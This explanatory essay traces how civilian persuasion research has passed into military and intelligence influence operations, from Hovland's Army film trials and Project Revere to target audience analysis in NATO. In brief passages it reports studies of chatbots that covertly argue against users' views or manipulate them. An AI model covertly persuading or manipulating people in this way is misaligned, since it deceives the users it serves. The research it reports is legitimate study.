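# How civilian persuasion research passes into influence operations

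## Persuasion research, influence operations and how a link between them is shown

In 2010 Huffaker, in *Dimensions of Leadership and Social Influence in Online Communities*, analysed 632,622 messages from 33,450 people in 16 Google discussion groups to find out who becomes a leader there. The next year Dhami (2011), in *Behavioural Science Support for JTRIG's Effects and Online HUMINT Operations*, cited the study in a top-secret report on how staff at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, could run better covert operations online. (JTRIG was the GCHQ unit concerned, and HUMINT is shorthand for intelligence that comes from people.)

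Most research on persuasion serves civilian ends. Health agencies pay for studies of how to get people vaccinated, campaigns for studies of how to get their supporters to vote, and firms for studies of how to sell things. Since the 1940s, armed forces, intelligence agencies, political consultancies and state propaganda bodies have taken up some of this work. It is harder to establish how much they took, and how much it helped them, than the GCHQ citation might suggest, because a citation shows little more than that somebody had read a paper, or at least listed it.

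### The terms

*Persuasion* means changing someone's belief or action by communication, whether or not the means are fair. A friend who argues for one restaurant over another is persuading, and so is a friend who lies about the other restaurant's hygiene rating. The lie is also *manipulation*, which influences people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, whereas fair persuasion gives them reasons they can inspect. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study. They hold that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, while manipulation avoids or weakens that scrutiny.

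Philosophers still disagree about what exactly counts as manipulation. One influential definition treats it as hidden influence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. Forged letters and fake supporters are easier to classify as manipulation.

A *nudge* is a change in how a choice is presented that shifts what people choose without banning options or changing prices much. The usual example is a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level. A surgeon who says that an operation has a 90% survival rate, without mentioning the 10% death rate, is also nudging. Defenders of nudges argue that some food has to go at eye level, so the manager may as well make it the healthier food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that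 passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into each other, but this does not entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the closing door. Many nudges need no argument, which is part of the appeal of nudge research to an operator with weak arguments.

An *influence operation* is an organised effort by a state, armed force, party or hired firm to change what a chosen audience believes or does, often with its source hidden. *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* (Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more broadly, to include a billboard for a fast-food chain. Even the narrower definition covers a government's polio vaccination drive and a party's campaign video, so calling something an influence operation does not condemn it. Critics usually object to concealment or falsehood. During the occupation of Iraq, for instance, the US military secretly paid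 Iraqi newspapers to run stories that American troops had written.

*Psychological operations* is the military name for planned messages meant to change the attitudes or behaviour of foreign audiences. A familiar example is a leaflet telling enemy soldiers how to surrender safely. US documents from 2010 onwards mostly use the term "military information support operations", which officials chose because it sounded milder. The Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) restored the old name on 2 December 2025 and treats the two terms as interchangeable.

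Finally, *dual-use research* is research done for a good purpose whose results can also serve a harmful one. A study of which wording gets customers to open an email from their bank will help both the bank and a fraudster posing as the bank. The worry is older than the study of online persuasion. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* illustrates it with the nuclear physicists who doubted whether they should join the Manhattan Project. In security policy, according to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, the term refers to legitimate science that someone could misuse to make prohibited weapons, and most of the rules concern biology. Persuasion is covered only marginally. The World Health Organization (WHO) lists manipulation of how people think or behave among the risks of new neuroscience in its life-sciences framework. Some persuasion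 researchers now apply the label to their own work. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) withholds its prompts for generating misleading claims because of their "dual-use potential". That may still be unusual. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), many researchers even in the life sciences do not fully recognise when their own work has such potential.

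### Six routes and the traces they leave

Research can reach an operator in several ways, and each leaves a different kind of evidence.

| Route of transfer | What reaches the operator | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Published literature | Findings that anyone can read | Citations, reading lists, footnotes in manuals |
| People | A researcher who joins, advises or briefs the operator | Job records, author affiliations, minutes; often nothing |
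| Money | Research that the operator pays for | Contracts, budgets, acknowledgements in papers |
| Data | Records about individuals that researchers collected | Licences, file transfers, findings of data-protection inquiries |
| Training | A course that teaches staff the method | Syllabuses, slides, invoices |
| Software | A tool or model with the method built in | Code, download and account logs, technical fingerprints |

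Research can pass into an operation by several routes at once. In the GCHQ case, a psychologist at a defence laboratory (people) summarised journal articles (published literature) and recommended a course for staff (training). Funding is harder to classify, because an operator who paid for a study did not simply borrow it from civilians. A link through software can be hard to show, because someone can run a tool without having heard of the research behind it, and then there will be no reading list to find.

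Economists who study how university research reaches firms and governments have met the same difficulty. Arundel and Es-Sadki, in *Toward a Comprehensive Set of Metrics for Knowledge Transfer*, cite a list of twenty-one channels, from publications to personal contacts, and note that most studies concentrate on patents and licences, partly because these leave an electronic trail. Yet licences brought in only £176 million of the £4.2 billion that British universities earned from knowledge transfer in 2015–16. In one province of northern Italy, about half of all transfer from public research bodies happened through personal interaction. Nobody has comparable figures for influence operations. If the pattern is at all similar, a search through footnotes will miss much of the transfer and make published literature look more important than it was.

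### Four questions

Four questions help to separate a demonstrated link from an apparent one:

1. **Access.** Does a document show that the operator had the research?
2. **Use.** Did the operator apply it in an actual operation?
3. **Effect.** Did the operation change what the audience believed or did?
4. **Counterfactual.** What would the operator have known, or been able to do, if the researchers had not published?

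In an invented example, a university team finds that villagers are more likely to get vaccinated after a text message saying that most of their neighbours already have. Two years later, the paper is on the reading list of an army's influence course, so the army had access to it. An officer who never took the course plans a campaign to get villagers to hand in their rifles. His leaflets say that most households nearby have given up their weapons, much as he sold kitchens before he joined the army by telling people that the whole street was getting one. More rifles come in that month, but the government also doubled its payment per rifle that month. A journalist with the reading list could truthfully write that the army had the study. The headline "Army uses vaccine research to disarm villages" would be false, although every fact visible from outside seems to fit it.

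Practitioners often use a technique before researchers name it. In *Psychology as a Warfighting Domain*, Soffer, Matherly and Stelmack (2020) explain American posters of the First World War by social identity theory, which says that people draw pride from the groups they belong to. They cite work from 1970 for the theory and acknowledge that nobody had formally stated it when the posters went up. A resemblance between an operation and a published theory is therefore weak evidence that the operation drew on the research.

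Even less is known about the effects of influence operations. The Carnegie Endowment's *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* calls the empirical research on what such operations do to people and societies "limited and scattered". Bryant, writing from the headquarters of the US Marine Corps in *Illustrative Examples of How to Measure Influence Operations*, says that professionals in the field have always struggled to measure their own effectiveness. The literature often cites signs that the operator was pleased instead of measurements. Soffer and colleagues call the American propaganda of the First World War very successful, and add that the government reused much of it in the Second. The reuse shows that officials liked the posters, but not whether the posters changed anyone's mind. Yadav and colleagues are more careful about the campaign to justify the invasion of Iraq. They find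 it hard to say whether the invasion would have happened without the campaign, although some 77% of Americans supported the war by April 2003.

### How a trial measures persuasion

A randomised trial is the best way to test whether a message has an effect. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people, a quarter of whom support some policy. A computer randomly assigns each person to one of two groups of 1,000. One group reads a message in favour of the policy, and the other, the control group, reads something unrelated. Afterwards, 380 people in the message group support the policy, compared with 300 in the control group.

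Support rose from 25% to 38% in the message group, but not all of that rise can be credited to the message. Support also rose to 30% in the control group, which did not see it, perhaps because of something in the news. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and the estimated effect of the message is the difference between 38% and 30%, or 8 percentage points. For every hundred people who read the message, about eight more end up as supporters than would have without it. A press release could describe the same result as a 27% increase, since 8 is 27% of 30. Chance differences between the groups can also produce a gap, so researchers report a range around the estimate, called the 95% confidence interval. With groups of this size, it runs from about 4 to 12 points.

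The measured effect of persuasion can depend heavily on the setting. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views on universal basic income. They estimate that this would shift the vote by 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert campaign may have had no effect. They estimate that one openly persuasive conversation inside a survey would shift it by 21 points.

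Three details of design decide what such a figure means.

Many trials measure attitudes in points on a scale rather than counting supporters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) asked people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the treatment. An average rise of 10 points on that scale is different from a rise of 10 percentage points in support. If everybody moved from 20 to 30, the policy would have as many supporters as before. In the basic income experiment, the 21-point shift in votes corresponds to about half a point on a five-point scale.

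The control group matters just as much. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the control group chatted with the same kind of AI about a neutral topic such as recycling, so the comparison measures the full effect of the persuasive conversation. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favored one side. Their figures therefore measure what a conversation adds to the effect of reading such cards, which is a harder test, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

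The choice of outcome also matters, because people can tell a researcher they have changed their minds without giving anything up. The first of these two trials therefore looked at petitions and donations, and Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to commit money.

Even a well-designed trial measures people who agreed to take part and mostly read the message, an audience that an operator does not have. If only one in twenty of the intended targets reads the message, an effect of 8 points among readers becomes 0.4 points across all targets. A published effect is therefore some evidence that a method can work, but much weaker evidence that it worked when an army or a consultancy tried it.

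A trial can withhold a message from half of its participants, but it also cannot show, for example, what GCHQ would have done without Huffaker's paper. The evidence for that has to be indirect: whether staff already used the technique, whether textbooks or advertising manuals taught it, and how soon another team would have published the same thing.

### Which cases come to light

Most of what is known comes from leaks, official inquiries and archives that governments have opened. The GCHQ report became public only because The Intercept (2015) published it, four years after Dhami wrote it. GCHQ's only on-the-record comment was its standard statement that its activities are lawful. A whistleblower, journalists and regulators exposed the activities of Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy.

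Britain and the United States are over-represented among the known cases because their press prints leaks, their legislatures summon witnesses, and their archives open after some decades. They may have borrowed less from persuasion research than Russia or China did. Older cases are also over-represented, since files from the 1950s are now open while recent files remain closed.

Failures are the largest gap in the known cases. A unit that tried a method from a study and dropped it when nothing happened has little reason to write this down, and newspapers have little reason to report it. Successful secret operations are missing too, but the people who talk about borrowed methods tend to have an interest in making them sound powerful, since contractors want the next contract and critics want to alarm the public. Known cases can show that a transfer happened and how, but not what share of persuasion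 studies operators have taken up or what share of borrowed methods worked, because nobody knows how many studies operators read and put aside.

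## Communication research and psychological warfare, 1940 to 1965

The US military paid for some of the founding experiments in persuasion research and supplied the subjects, and universities took over the results after the Second World War. The usual worry is about the opposite path, in which an army picks up a harmless civilian study.

### Hovland's experiments on soldiers

During the Second World War the US Army showed recruits *Why We Fight*, a series of films that the Hollywood director Frank Capra made to explain the war to them. The Army also employed a team of psychologists, led by Carl Hovland of Yale, to find out whether such films worked. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949).

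To test one of the films, *The Battle of Britain*, the team surveyed about 4,200 soldiers, half of whom saw it. According to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (1983), the team took the precaution of matching companies of soldiers by traits such as age and test scores, and told the men they were filling in a general opinion survey. When men had to answer twice, the second questionnaire had "REVISED" printed at the top so that they wouldn't wonder why they were getting it again.

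A week after the film, 78% of the men who had seen it knew that the Germans had failed to destroy British planes on the ground because the British had scattered them around the edges of the airfields. Only 21% of the control group knew this. Opinions changed less. Among viewers, 58% thought the bombing of Britain was an attempt to invade and conquer it, against 43% of the control group. The Army's ultimate aim was to make recruits more willing to fight. The film was expensive, some of the best film-makers in the country had made it, and the audience could not walk out, yet it had almost no effect on that willingness: 41% of viewers wanted to join the fighting overseas, against 38% of the control group.

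By early 1945 Germany was collapsing, and the Army's problem was now that many soldiers assumed Japan would soon follow. Hovland's team wrote two radio programmes arguing that the Pacific war would last at least two years after victory in Europe. One ran for fifteen minutes and gave only the reasons to expect a long war, such as the distances involved and the size of the Japanese army. The other gave the same reasons and spent four more minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority. This second programme was "two-sided" only in a limited sense, since it reached the same conclusion and gave the other side less time.

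In *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, Schramm (1954) reprinted the team's report on the trial, which covered 625 men in 24 platoons. Eight platoons heard one programme, eight heard the other, and eight heard neither. The team asked every man, before and after, how long he thought the Pacific war would last. They took the percentage who lengthened their estimate by at least half a year, subtracted the percentage who shortened it by as much, and then subtracted the control group's figure.

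Across all the men, the one-sided and two-sided programmes did about equally well. Among those who had expected a war of less than two years, the two-sided programme did better, with a net effect of 48 percentage points against 36 for the one-sided programme. Among men who already expected a long war, it did worse (23 against 52). The two-sided programme did better with high-school graduates (49 against 35) and worse with everyone else (31 against 46).

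| Men's starting opinion and schooling | One-sided programme | Two-sided programme |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a short war, did not finish high school | 44 | 51 |
| Expected a short war, finished high school | 30 | 44 |
| Expected a long war, did not finish high school | 64 | −3 |
| Expected a long war, finished high school | 39 | 54 |

The two-sided programme did better in three of the four groups in the table, including graduates who already agreed with it. This supports a narrower conclusion than the team's summary, which was that two-sided messages suit opponents and one-sided messages suit people who already agree. The advice to give supporters only one side rests on the third row, the non-graduates who already agreed. Only about one man in four started out expecting a long war, so perhaps 25 or 30 men in that row heard each version. The team put the odds of such a gap arising by chance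 at less than one in a hundred. But they had assigned whole platoons to the programmes, and men who live and train together influence each other, so the true odds were probably higher.

Neither programme in the trial mentioned that Russia might join the war against Japan, because the Army could take no position on that. The omission drew complaints from 23% of the men who heard the two-sided version and 13% of those who heard the one-sided version. Hovland's team concluded that a speaker who appears to cover both sides may backfire by leaving out any important objection the audience knows of.

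The programmes were wrong. Japan surrendered about three months after victory in Europe, so the men who lengthened their estimates had made them less accurate. The team had used official material and believed the conclusion, but the trial measured only persuasion, so it would have given the same figures for a deliberate lie.

Hovland's team questioned some viewers of *The Battle of Britain* after one week and others after nine. The nine-week group remembered only about half as many of the facts. Yet according to Lowery and De Fleur, the film's effect was larger after nine weeks on more than half of 15 opinion questions, and smaller on about a third. The team called the growth a "sleeper effect". They suggested that men who distrusted the film as propaganda discounted its message at first, but later remembered the message and forgot where they had heard it.

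Hovland continued studying the question when he returned to Yale. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles under different names. Some read an article on atomic submarines attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others were told it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Immediately afterward, the trusted sources had changed more minds, but four weeks later the gap had closed. That result would appeal to anyone broadcasting to an enemy population, since the audience starts out distrusting the source. However, the main analysis rested on 61 Yale students, who had little reason to resist a view about submarines.

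This was one of many studies in the Yale persuasion programme, which varied one factor at a time, such as the speaker's credibility, the order and content of the arguments, or how much the message frightened people. The funding was now civilian, and *Mass media effects*, a set of university lecture notes, credits Hovland with a Rockefeller grant of $370,000. The Army had released its wartime data to a civilian committee, and Princeton University Press published the film experiments. The Social Science Research Council, which had sponsored the book, said in announcing it that the experiments designed to extend scientific knowledge had proved more practical than those designed to evaluate a particular film. If that is right, persuasion research is hard to divide into harmless theory and useful military work.

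### Project Revere

During the Korean War, American forces dropped billions of leaflets, mostly with little success. The US Air Force paid a group of sociologists at the University of Washington, under Stuart Dodd, to study how such leaflets work. Psywarrior's *Project Revere* puts the budget at $300,000, a very large sum for sociologists at the time. Between 1951 and 1953 the group dropped leaflets over American towns. De Fleur was one of the researchers, so Lowery and De Fleur's account reflects both his first-hand knowledge and his loyalties.

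The first difficulty was getting people to pass a message on. After several failures, the team offered free coffee. In a town of about a thousand people, they posed as staff of a coffee company, taught 17% of households the slogan "Gold Shield Coffee; Good as Gold!" and gave each of these households a pound of coffee. They promised another pound to every household in town that knew the slogan three days later, and dropped 30,000 leaflets that advertised the offer without stating the slogan. Interviewers leaving by the front door often saw the householder run out of the back to tell a neighbour.

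Three days later, 84% of the people interviewed knew some recognisable version of the slogan. The further a person was from the original households, the fewer of the six words their version contained, and "Gold Shield Coffee" was often missing. Some people had changed the rest to "pure gold" or a "pot of gold", and one recited a rival brand's slogan. The team concluded that communicators who want people to get a message accurately have to deliver it to them directly.

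They therefore asked how many leaflets that takes. Nineteenth-century psychologists had found that the stronger a sensation already is, the more a stimulus must grow before a person notices the difference. Dodd's group assumed that a town behaves in a similar way: the gain from extra leaflets is proportional to the increase divided by the number already dropped. Whenever the number doubles, that ratio is one, so every doubling should add the same number of percentage points. In symbols,

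p = a log₂ r + b,

where p is the percentage of people who know the message, r is the number of leaflets per resident, and a and b are constants to be estimated from the data.

To test this, the team dropped leaflets on eight small towns in Washington State, from one for every four residents in Orting to 32 for each resident in McCleary. The leaflets said that an enemy raid could knock out radios and telephones, and asked people to spread the word. Three days later, 25% of those interviewed in Orting and 88% in McCleary knew the message. In the fitted curve, a was about 9 points and b was about 43%. In a town of a thousand people, going from a quarter of a leaflet per resident to half a leaflet takes 250 more leaflets, while going from 16 to 32 takes 16,000 more for the same predicted gain of 9 points.

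The curve fits fairly well, but only one town received each number of leaflets per person, so the effect of the leaflets can't be separated from anything unusual about the town. Residents of the town with one leaflet per person learned less than those of the town with half as many. The leaflet also included a reply postcard, and the town with eight leaflets per person had a better return than those with 16 and 32 because local civil defence volunteers there had decided on their own to make the test a success. The formula also predicts that more than 100% of residents will know the message once a plane drops about 90 leaflets per person, so at best it describes a middle range.

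Leaflets also travelled between people. In the four towns with the fewest, 63% of those who knew the message had got it through somebody else, against 48% in the four towns with the most. Children were the main carriers. They picked the leaflets up, told their friends and took them home to their parents. (Social media later gave the US military a new reason to pay for research on how messages spread.)

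The researchers published nearly everything that an operator might have wanted from the project. Seven doctoral dissertations and many journal articles came out during the project or soon after, followed by a book, *The Flow of Information*, in 1958. According to Lowery and De Fleur, the Air Force imposed few restrictions and wanted basic research. Psywarrior's *Civilian Leaflets Dropped as a Political Gesture* describes a more practical aim of finding formulas that would get people to pass on and obey leaflets in future wars. Both accounts may be true, since the sponsor had a practical problem and the researchers wanted to do sociology. The residents were told of neither aim and heard only about civil defence or coffee.

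The Air Force may never have used the formula to plan a drop, and Lowery and De Fleur give no example. A North Korean soldier who picked up an American leaflet also took a risk that the people of Orting did not.

### Open and hidden sponsors

Like the sociologists in Washington, who knew they were working for the Air Force, the scholars in Project Troy broadly knew who their sponsor was. In 1950 the State Department asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) how to get Voice of America broadcasts past Soviet jamming. The physicists, engineers and social scientists who took part decided that jamming was only part of the problem and widened the study to political warfare in general. They delivered a secret report early in 1951. The project's most durable result was probably the Center for International Studies, which MIT set up partly to continue such work, with some early money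 from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). A research centre can be more useful to a sponsor than any single finding because its staff can also work on later problems.

The Human Ecology Fund was a CIA front that operated from the mid-1950s to 1965 as a private foundation for research on people and their surroundings. It gave grants to respectable academics and supported work on interrogation and the control of behaviour as well as fairly ordinary social science. The journalist John Marks, who obtained the agency's files in the 1970s, found that grantees varied in how much they knew about the CIA's role. Jay Schulman, a left-wing sociologist at Rutgers, took the fund's money for a study of Hungarian refugees and later blamed his own naivety for not asking where it came from. The psychologist Charles Osgood had written to the CIA for support before the fund approached him.

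Osgood's grant is the most relevant to persuasion. He had developed the "semantic differential", which measures what a word means to people by having them rate it on seven-step scales such as good to bad. The fund paid him to extend this work across cultures. Marks reports that CIA officials hoped it would help them choose words for propaganda in foreign languages. The grant let Osgood pursue a question he already cared about while giving the agency results it could read. Readers of his papers would not have been able to tell that an intelligence agency was interested.

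In 1964 the US Army began planning Project Camelot, a multimillion-dollar study of what causes revolts in developing countries and how governments can prevent them. A research office at American University in Washington ran it. The American social scientists who joined knew that the Army was paying, but Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist who approached colleagues in Chile about the project, hid the Army's role from them. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who had declined an invitation that disclosed the sponsor, showed the Chileans what it said. After an outcry in the Chilean press and parliament, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara cancelled the project in July 1965. It had barely got beyond planning, so it provides no evidence on whether such research would have helped the Army, but the outcry shows how much the sponsor's identity mattered to the people the researchers wanted to study.

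Budgets and contracts are better evidence of such links than the researchers' own word, since Schulman could have sincerely denied ever working for an intelligence agency.

### Simpson's argument and the replies to it

Christopher Simpson's *Science of Coercion* (1994) is the best-known account of how this funding shaped what researchers came to believe. Simpson argues that government psychological warfare programmes helped to turn the study of mass communication into a university discipline and left it with a lasting bias. Officials wanted to know how people in authority could influence a mass audience. Researchers who studied that question got grants, which brought them influence over journals, appointments and students. In time, Simpson says, researchers mistook this one kind of communication for communication in general.

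*Science of Coercion* estimates that federal agencies spent as much as $1 billion a year on psychological warfare in the early 1950s, of which $7 million to $13 million went to related research at universities and think tanks. That was only about 1% of the total, but the agencies supplied most of the money for large communication studies between 1945 and 1960. For years they provided over 75% of the annual budgets of leading centres at Columbia, Princeton and MIT.

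Simpson claims that officials influenced who got to speak with authority, not that they dictated findings. This claim is more plausible but harder to test. He acknowledges that academic debates and commercial research also shaped the field, and that funding alone cannot create an intellectual climate. He suspects that the programmes were better at winning over the scientists than at winning over the foreign audiences.

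Participants reply, as in Lowery and De Fleur, that the military gave them money and left them alone. This does not really answer Simpson, because a sponsor who picks the right people doesn't need to direct them. The results are a better objection. Hovland reported that the Army's films had little effect on motivation, and the Revere group that word of mouth distorted even a six-word message. A field that existed to flatter its sponsors would have reported more encouraging results. Simpson could correctly answer that these studies still looked at communication from the sender's perspective. But that perspective also interested advertisers, teachers and health officials, and it might have dominated without military grants.

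In a 2010 review of historians' work on the social sciences, David Engerman warned against treating all social science done during the Cold War as a product of it. Many scholars were continuing arguments inherited from their teachers, or using methods and contacts from the Second World War, and government money affected what they wrote in varied and sometimes unexpected ways. Hovland fits this description fairly well. His main questions came out of work for the Army in 1945, before the Cold War, and he pursued them at Yale with foundation money. Simpson, however, argues that the big foundations usually coordinated their communication grants with government propaganda and intelligence programmes. Whether this was true of any particular grant has to be established from the files.

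Simpson seems to be right about who funded the research and that the money helped certain people and centres to prosper. He also makes a stronger claim, that without this funding the field would have thought about communication in a substantially different way, but the budgets cannot show whether that is true. His book has had limited influence within the field. Robert McChesney, a communication scholar who admires it, concedes in his introduction to the later edition that it never became a standard text for graduate students. This neglect does not show that Simpson is wrong, and his admirers would say that his theory predicts it.

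### Whether civilian research migrated

The military ordered Hovland's film experiments and Project Revere rather than taking them over from civilian laboratories, so "benign research that migrated" is a poor description of most of this period. Calling the studies corrupted from the start would be just as misleading. The Army used the results to learn how to talk to doubtful recruits, and a health department could use the same results to learn how to talk to doubtful parents.

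Some ideas did pass from civilian research into influence operations. Dodd's leaflet formula came from the psychology of sensation, and Osgood had developed his rating scales before the CIA paid him to take them further. In both cases, however, the Air Force or the CIA hired the researchers instead of just reading their published work. Keeping the results out of journals would have denied them to teachers, advertisers and the Soviet Union, but not to the two organizations that had paid for them.

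The results could also return to the government after they had become civilian science. Schramm assembled his 1954 collection because the United States Information Agency, which ran American propaganda abroad, needed material to train new staff in its research and evaluation branch. He had tested most of the readings on his students at the University of Illinois, and decided that the book would suit students of advertising and domestic politics just as well. Agency recruits who read the chapter on one-sided and two-sided messages would have been reading Army research that two university presses had published.

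## Target audience analysis in British, NATO and Canadian forces, 1990 to 2021

The US Army had to hire psychologists to find out how to persuade its own recruits. Half a century later, armed forces could buy a method ready-made. Nigel Oakes founded the Behavioural Dynamics Institute in 1990 to draw on academic psychology and anthropology. A British company, Strategic Communication Laboratories (SCL), sold the institute's approach as *target audience analysis*, the study of a group's motives, habits and social ties in order to plan how to change its behaviour. (SCL later became notorious for the election work of its offshoot Cambridge Analytica.)

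Steve Tatham, a Royal Navy officer who had commanded the British psychological operations group, was one of the method's main advocates. Tatham (2015) set out the claims made for the method in *Target Audience Analysis*, an article in a NATO magazine. By then he had left the Navy and was a contracted expert at a NATO centre that was about to teach the method. The article gave readers an email address at IOTA-Global, one of the two companies that would deliver the course. It is a good record of what the sellers promised but poor evidence that the method works.

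### Starting from behaviour

Suppose a foreign army wants villagers to stop sheltering insurgents. An advertising agency might advertise the good the army is doing on as many radios and billboards as the budget allows. If the campaign goes well, more villagers will like the army, but those with cousins among the insurgents may still shelter them.

Target audience analysis starts with the behaviour to be changed, in this case sheltering by villagers. The villagers don't have to like the army for the work to succeed, though that would be welcome. Researchers ask which groups encourage the sheltering or could stop it, then study what those groups value, whom they respect, what their neighbours expect of them and where they get their news. They base any message on this research, whereas a conventional campaign starts with a message written in a distant capital. Tatham adds that planners may have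 to influence one group in order to reach another, and that a message meant for one group can annoy others who hear it.

Two SCL employees designed a "dashboard" to show officials the results. Tatham's example comes from a real, partly redacted study that identified unmarried men aged 18 to 24 as the most influential group in the area. Traffic-light indicators show how these men would probably respond to a proposed course of action, and in this example they show a bad predicted response to a large injection of money. Tatham says that planners can model a strategy this way "to a very high degree of accuracy", but he mentions no case in which anyone compared the predictions with what the men then did.

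In his last job at the Ministry of Defence, Tatham also defined three grades of target audience analysis. Tier 3 is desk research, often in the analyst's own language, and yields only "assumed information". In Tier 2, soldiers or advisers talk to local people but follow no scientific method. In Tier 1, researchers work in the country, in its language, and test hypotheses about what motivates the audience's behaviour. The grades help buyers avoid paying for fieldwork and receiving desk research.

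The contrast with advertising is too sharp. Commercial advertisers also divide their customers into groups, study their motives and care a great deal about whether they buy the product. Tatham's complaint better fits the mass campaigns that NATO governments ran in Afghanistan, which he thought made money for marketing companies and achieved very little.

Consent is a clearer difference from civilian research. Tatham points out that researchers can do the work without people knowing that they are being studied or that a government is involved. He lists this among the method's features, though a university ethics committee would see it as a problem.

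### The argument of *Behavioural Conflict*

Tatham had already made the wider case in a book, *Behavioural Conflict*, with Major General Andrew Mackay, who commanded the British brigade in Helmand, southern Afghanistan, in 2007 and 2008. Between them they had run operations in Iraq and Afghanistan centred on influence. In a Gulf News article, the psychologist Vaughan Bell called the book a core text for a new generation of officers. In his summary, armies should try to change what people do, because research has long shown that beliefs and attitudes predict behaviour rather poorly.

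In the classic demonstration, from the 1930s, the American sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Chinese people was common at the time, but only one of the about 250 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to these places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90% of those that replied said no.

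His experiment was flawed because whoever answered the letter may not have been the person at the front desk, and because the couple had arrived with a white professor. Later psychologists also found that attitudes predict behaviour much better when the question is specific. For example, someone's opinion of recycling bottles predicts whether they will recycle their bottles this week better than their concern for the environment, which is a weak predictor. So the research supports asking narrower questions at least as much as it supports ignoring attitudes.

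Mackay and Tatham were right that an army can change people's opinions and gain nothing from it. Hovland's team had seen this in 1943, when a film changed soldiers' opinions but barely changed their willingness to fight. In Bell's Afghan example, foreign governments worked hard to persuade Afghans to support democracy, but a man's decision to help the insurgents might depend on whether he could feed his family, whom he feared, or which side his relatives were on. If researchers found that poverty was the main reason in a district, the army could try financial support there and see whether attacks fell.

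In Tatham's redacted study, however, money was to be avoided. The two examples are consistent, since the method's advocates deny that any one approach works everywhere. But this also makes the method hard to refute, because advocates can blame any failed operation on poor audience analysis.

Much of Tatham's other evidence from Afghanistan concerns British ignorance. He quotes Matt Cavanagh, a former Labour adviser, who wrote that nobody in the British system knew much about Helmand's insurgency, opium trade or tribal politics when planning began in 2006. He also quotes Mike Martin, a former army captain, who concluded that people in Helmand exploited this ignorance and that the British often made the conflict worse. This evidence is a strong reason to learn more about Helmand but a weaker one to buy SCL's method, because Martin reached his conclusions by compiling an oral history.

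### The course in Riga

NATO's new Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, Latvia, planned to teach the method with help from a C$1 million Canadian donation. According to Tatham, SCL and IOTA-Global would train 20 or more students from across the alliance for about eight weeks in the summer of 2015. On the first morning, the students would learn why attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour. The centre would then become an accredited training facility, and the students would take the method back to their headquarters.

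The institute drew on academic psychology, SCL packaged the material, and the donation paid for the teaching. Tatham moved from the British forces to the centre, bringing his knowledge and enthusiasm. A NATO officer could finish the course without reading any of the psychology papers behind it.

### American complaints about the science

In 2011 the psychologist Sara King published a guide for civilians to the US military's work on social influence. Mind Hacks' *Total information war* (2011) quotes her account, in which military thinkers expected America's future enemies to be small groups trying to win popular support and wear down the public's will to fight. They also expected physical battles to serve mainly psychological ends, so social influence was becoming a central part of war.

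King describes a very broad category of "information operations". According to Bell's summary of her paper, it includes programmes to change behaviour, computer hacking and attempts to steer the news, which could range from supplying vetted video to having people secretly post talking points in comment sections. Bell notes that bombing an enemy radio station would also count. Civilian psychology is relevant to only some of these activities, so a large budget for information operations does not show how much psychology the military had borrowed.

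*The Need for Intelligence Community Sponsored Influence Research*, a later paper by Spitaletta, Seese and McCulloh submitted to the US National Academies, suggests that American forces borrowed less from research than they needed. It says that psychological operations have historically rested on scientific findings, but that practice has drifted away from them and become less effective. US doctrine calls target audience analysis the cornerstone of these operations, but the paper says that reviewers have repeatedly found the analysis inadequate.

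The three authors cite five works to support this complaint: one by Tatham, one he co-wrote, one McCulloh co-wrote, a 2005 National Defense University review, and a 2012 study by the think tank RAND. Tatham's co-written paper, subtitled "Why RAND Missed the Point", is a reply to the RAND study. The complaint is probably still correct, since people who disagreed about much else agreed on it. But the three authors worked at a Johns Hopkins laboratory and were asking the government to spend more on influence research, so they had a reason to describe the gap as large.

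Their reading list is mostly public and includes Robert Cialdini's textbook on influence and B. J. Fogg's book on how computers persuade people. They also recommend learning from online retailers and political campaigns. American units had been free to read the textbooks for years but, according to Spitaletta and colleagues, often lacked the money and trained people to do the research properly. If so, keeping the textbooks out of print would have made little difference to these units, because they already had trouble using them.

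### Public affairs officers in Canada

In Canada, the training went mainly to people whose usual job was to answer journalists' questions. Boudreau (2022) recounts this in *The Rise and Fall of Military Strategic Communications at National Defence 2015-2021*, using internal documents and interviews. Boudreau, a retired colonel and former public affairs officer, strongly disapproves of what happened to his old profession, but he quotes the documents at length.

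In 2015 General Jonathan Vance, the new head of the Canadian Armed Forces, wanted the military to coordinate all its words and actions to influence audiences better. Public affairs staff took the lead. Canadian policy had long kept them apart from psychological operations staff so that reporters could trust what they were told, and Vance said this separation had to stay. The planners then looked for ways to bring the two groups together while appearing to keep them apart. One option was for officers engaged in traditional, truthful communication to wear an armband or badge. It was cheap but scored lowest of the three options the planners rated.

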